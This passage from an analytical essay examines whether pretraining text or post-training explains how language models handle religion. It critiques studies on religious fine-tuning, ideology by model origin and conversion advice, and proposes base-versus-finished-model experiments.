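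A gain would show that more text helps, but not that a shortage caused the original weakness. To test the cause, a researcher would have to train models from scratch with and without that text, which is affordable only for small models. Wettig and colleagues needed about 360 hours of computing on a single advanced chip to train all 512 of their models. Models that small can't argue as a Thomist would, but a researcher can measure how well they predict passages written by Thomists and Kantians.

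An early experiment with religious texts shows why the comparison texts matter. In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) further trained copies of GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on the Bible, the Quran, the Buddhist Pali canon, the Vedas or the Tanakh (the Hebrew Bible). They then tested how well each copy detected hate speech against religious groups. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that were flagged.

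| Further training | Against Christians | Against Muslims | Against Jews | Against Buddhists | Against Hindus | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 53.3 | 54.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 | 53.3 |
| Bible | 43.7 | 61.8 | 64.4 | 38.9 | 41.0 | 62.4 |
| Quran | 38.3 | 56.3 | 58.3 | 36.1 | 37.5 | 56.9 |
| Pali canon | 38.0 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 54.4 |
| Vedas | 45.4 | 66.6 | 69.5 | 41.7 | 43.1 | 67.1 |
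| Tanakh | 46.2 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 36.3 | 36.9 | 59.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that spiritual content can improve a model's performance on tasks related to humanistic concerns, but their results give little support for this. For four of the five religious communities, another religion's canon improved detection of hate speech against the community more than its own canon did. The Vedas, for example, raised the score for hate speech against Muslims by 13 points, compared with three for the Quran. The improvement more likely came from a general change in the model, such as a greater tendency to answer "yes". The study had no secular comparison text, so it can't show whether a novel would have worked as well. It also didn't test whether the model could explain or defend any of the religions.

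In the same study, researchers also gave a range of language models questionnaires about religion. One was a Pew Research Center typology that sorts Americans into seven groups, from "Sunday Stalwarts" to "Solidly Secular". The researchers expected secular results, but most models came out as somewhat or highly religious, and only one as Solidly Secular. They infer that the pretraining text contains a lot of religious material. The questionnaire is poor evidence for this, though it may be true, because some items make no sense for a model, such as how often it attends services, and most of the models had also been through post-training.

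### Comparing a base model with its finished version

The most direct way to isolate the effects of post-training is to put the same questions to a base model, which has had only pretraining, and to the finished model built from it. Both learned from the same pretraining text, so any difference between their answers must come from later training or from how the researcher asked.

The way of asking needs care, because a base model continues text and may respond to a question with five more questions. The researcher can put a few question-and-answer pairs on unrelated subjects before each question and give both versions the same pairs. Here is an invented result, with depth scored from 1 to 4:

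| | Religious | Secular | Secular lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Finished model | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.5 |

Post-training improved secular answers more than religious ones, so 0.4 of the 0.5-point secular lead appeared at that stage. The researcher should check whether the lead remains when the prompt names a tradition. If it disappears, post-training changed the model's default answers but not its ability. Base models also write rambling answers that may score low on any subject, which could hide a gap that existed before post-training.

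The boundary between the stages is not sharp. Olmo 3's developers add question-and-answer pairs and chat examples late in the training of the base model, so the best version to compare is one saved before that point. Chatbots can also influence which web pages developers choose. Olmo 3's developers rated pages with a classifier whose examples of good text came partly from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that supplied many of the AllFaith questions. If ChatGPT's answers rarely mention religion, such a classifier might give slightly lower scores to pages that do. Nobody has tested this, but the religious share rose after filtering with DCLM-fasttext, a similar classifier, which is evidence against a strong effect.

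Liu and colleagues' results happen to include a rough test of post-training. LongChat 1.5, Vicuna 1.5 and Tulu 2 are all built on Meta's Llama 2, so they share most of their pretraining. On the questionnaire, LongChat fell among the "Relaxed Religious" and the other two among the "Religion Resisters". Their overall F1 scores for detecting hate speech were 72 for LongChat, 9 for Vicuna and 56 for Tulu 2. Later training can therefore make a very large difference to answers on religious subjects, although Vicuna's score is so low that it may have answered "no" nearly every time.

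### How answers vary with a model's origin

Evidence from politics suggests that a model's country of origin and the language of the prompt both affect how positively it describes people. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They first gave each model an ordinary request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden," then started a new conversation and had the same model rate how positively its description presented the person. This avoids asking a model for its opinions, which tends to produce inconsistent answers.

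The researchers tagged each figure with the causes that person supported or opposed. Models from Western countries were relatively positive about people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights, and models from Arab countries were relatively negative about them. Russian models were relatively favourable to defenders of traditional morality. The language of the prompt had similar effects. The contrast was sharpest between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models were much more positive about Hong Kong's opposition politicians, and the Chinese models were much more positive about Soviet and North Korean leaders.

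The title attributes these differences to the models' creators, but the study can't separate the creators' intentions from the text they had available. A Russian company, for example, is likely to train on more Russian text and to hire Russian speakers to rate answers. The language effect is a little more informative. When one model gives different descriptions in Arabic and English, the company is the same, so differences between Arabic and English texts are a plausible cause. But developers also post-train in several languages, and may do so unevenly. Only two models, Jais and Silma, represented the Arab countries. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from the ratings.

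*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* cites a later version of this study to support the view that models generally share a Western, secular-rationalist outlook. The 2024 results fit that view poorly because their main finding is that models from different regions differ.

Buyl and colleagues' method would transfer well to religious reasoning, which they did not study. A researcher could ask models from several countries, in several languages, to describe Aquinas, al-Ghazali, Kant and Peter Singer. Adherents could rate each account, or one AI judge could rate them all, so that no model rates its own account.

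### What the 36% in the conversion study can show

Israelsen and colleagues make the boldest claim about post-training in the research on religion. They conclude that it plays a crucial role because pretraining data alone is unlikely to explain the 36% of variation related to the models.

Of the 36%, 14.8 points reflect each model's overall tendency to encourage or discourage a change of faith, whatever the religions involved. Post-training is a plausible source of this tendency, since it shapes how cautious or agreeable a model is, and all three Anthropic models leaned towards discouragement. The other 21.1 points reflect how differently the models treated particular religions, with 12.5 points for the religion being joined and 8.6 for the religion being left. The cause of these differences is much less clear.

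Companies also pretrain their models differently, each choosing its own filters, languages and topic mix. In Wettig and colleagues' experiments, such choices changed the share of text about religion by a factor of 2.5 using the same crawl. A model trained on more Chinese text may well represent Buddhism differently. Since Israelsen and colleagues tested only finished models, their 36% covers every difference between the companies' methods, including model size.

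The 30% of variation that depended on the religions and was common to all the models calls for similar caution. It could come from the web text the models share or from post-training, since companies use similar methods. Some of the agreement may also reflect real differences between the religions.

An experiment could separate the causes by applying two post-training recipes to each of two base models. These invented figures show how much each resulting model prefers people joining Catholicism to leaving it:

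| | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Base model B | 0.8 | 0.0 |

In this example, changing the post-training recipe changes the preference by 0.8 and changing the base model changes it by 0.2, so post-training would be the main cause. Real models could show the opposite. The experiment is feasible because open base models and published recipes are available, and it could use the existing 182 prompts. Until someone runs it, Israelsen and colleagues' explanation is reasonable for the models' overall tone but unproven for their preferences among religions.

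### What developers' written rules cover

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe some of what the developers aim for in post-training. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* reports that both documents barely mention religion. Wingate and colleagues suggest that models may leave religion out because training rewards therapeutic and procedural advice.

Their claim concerns the 2025 version of the Model Spec. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None is specific to religion, but OpenAI now wants its models to serve what people value, within limits it sets. For many users, that includes their faith.

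Counting mentions also misses general rules that don't name religion but cover how a model should present it once the subject comes up. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, in terms that people who hold them would recognise. The second rule is very close to the definition of charity used here, and it applies to a Thomist's position as much as to a utilitarian's.

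General rules of this kind help much less in deciding whether to raise the subject. A model can follow all of them and still answer a grieving user without mentioning prayer, a congregation or a humanist celebrant. Wingate and colleagues seem to be right on that narrower point. Counting mentions of secular schools of thought in the same documents would be useful, because if the documents rarely mention Kant or humanism either, the omission is not specific to religion.

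A researcher could also test their explanation by putting the AllFaith questions to an open base model and to its finished version, and counting how often each mentions religion. If the base model did so in 30% of its answers and the finished version in 8%, post-training would account for most of the omission. If both did so in about 8%, the omission would more likely come from the pretraining text, since people who give advice online may also seldom mention religion.
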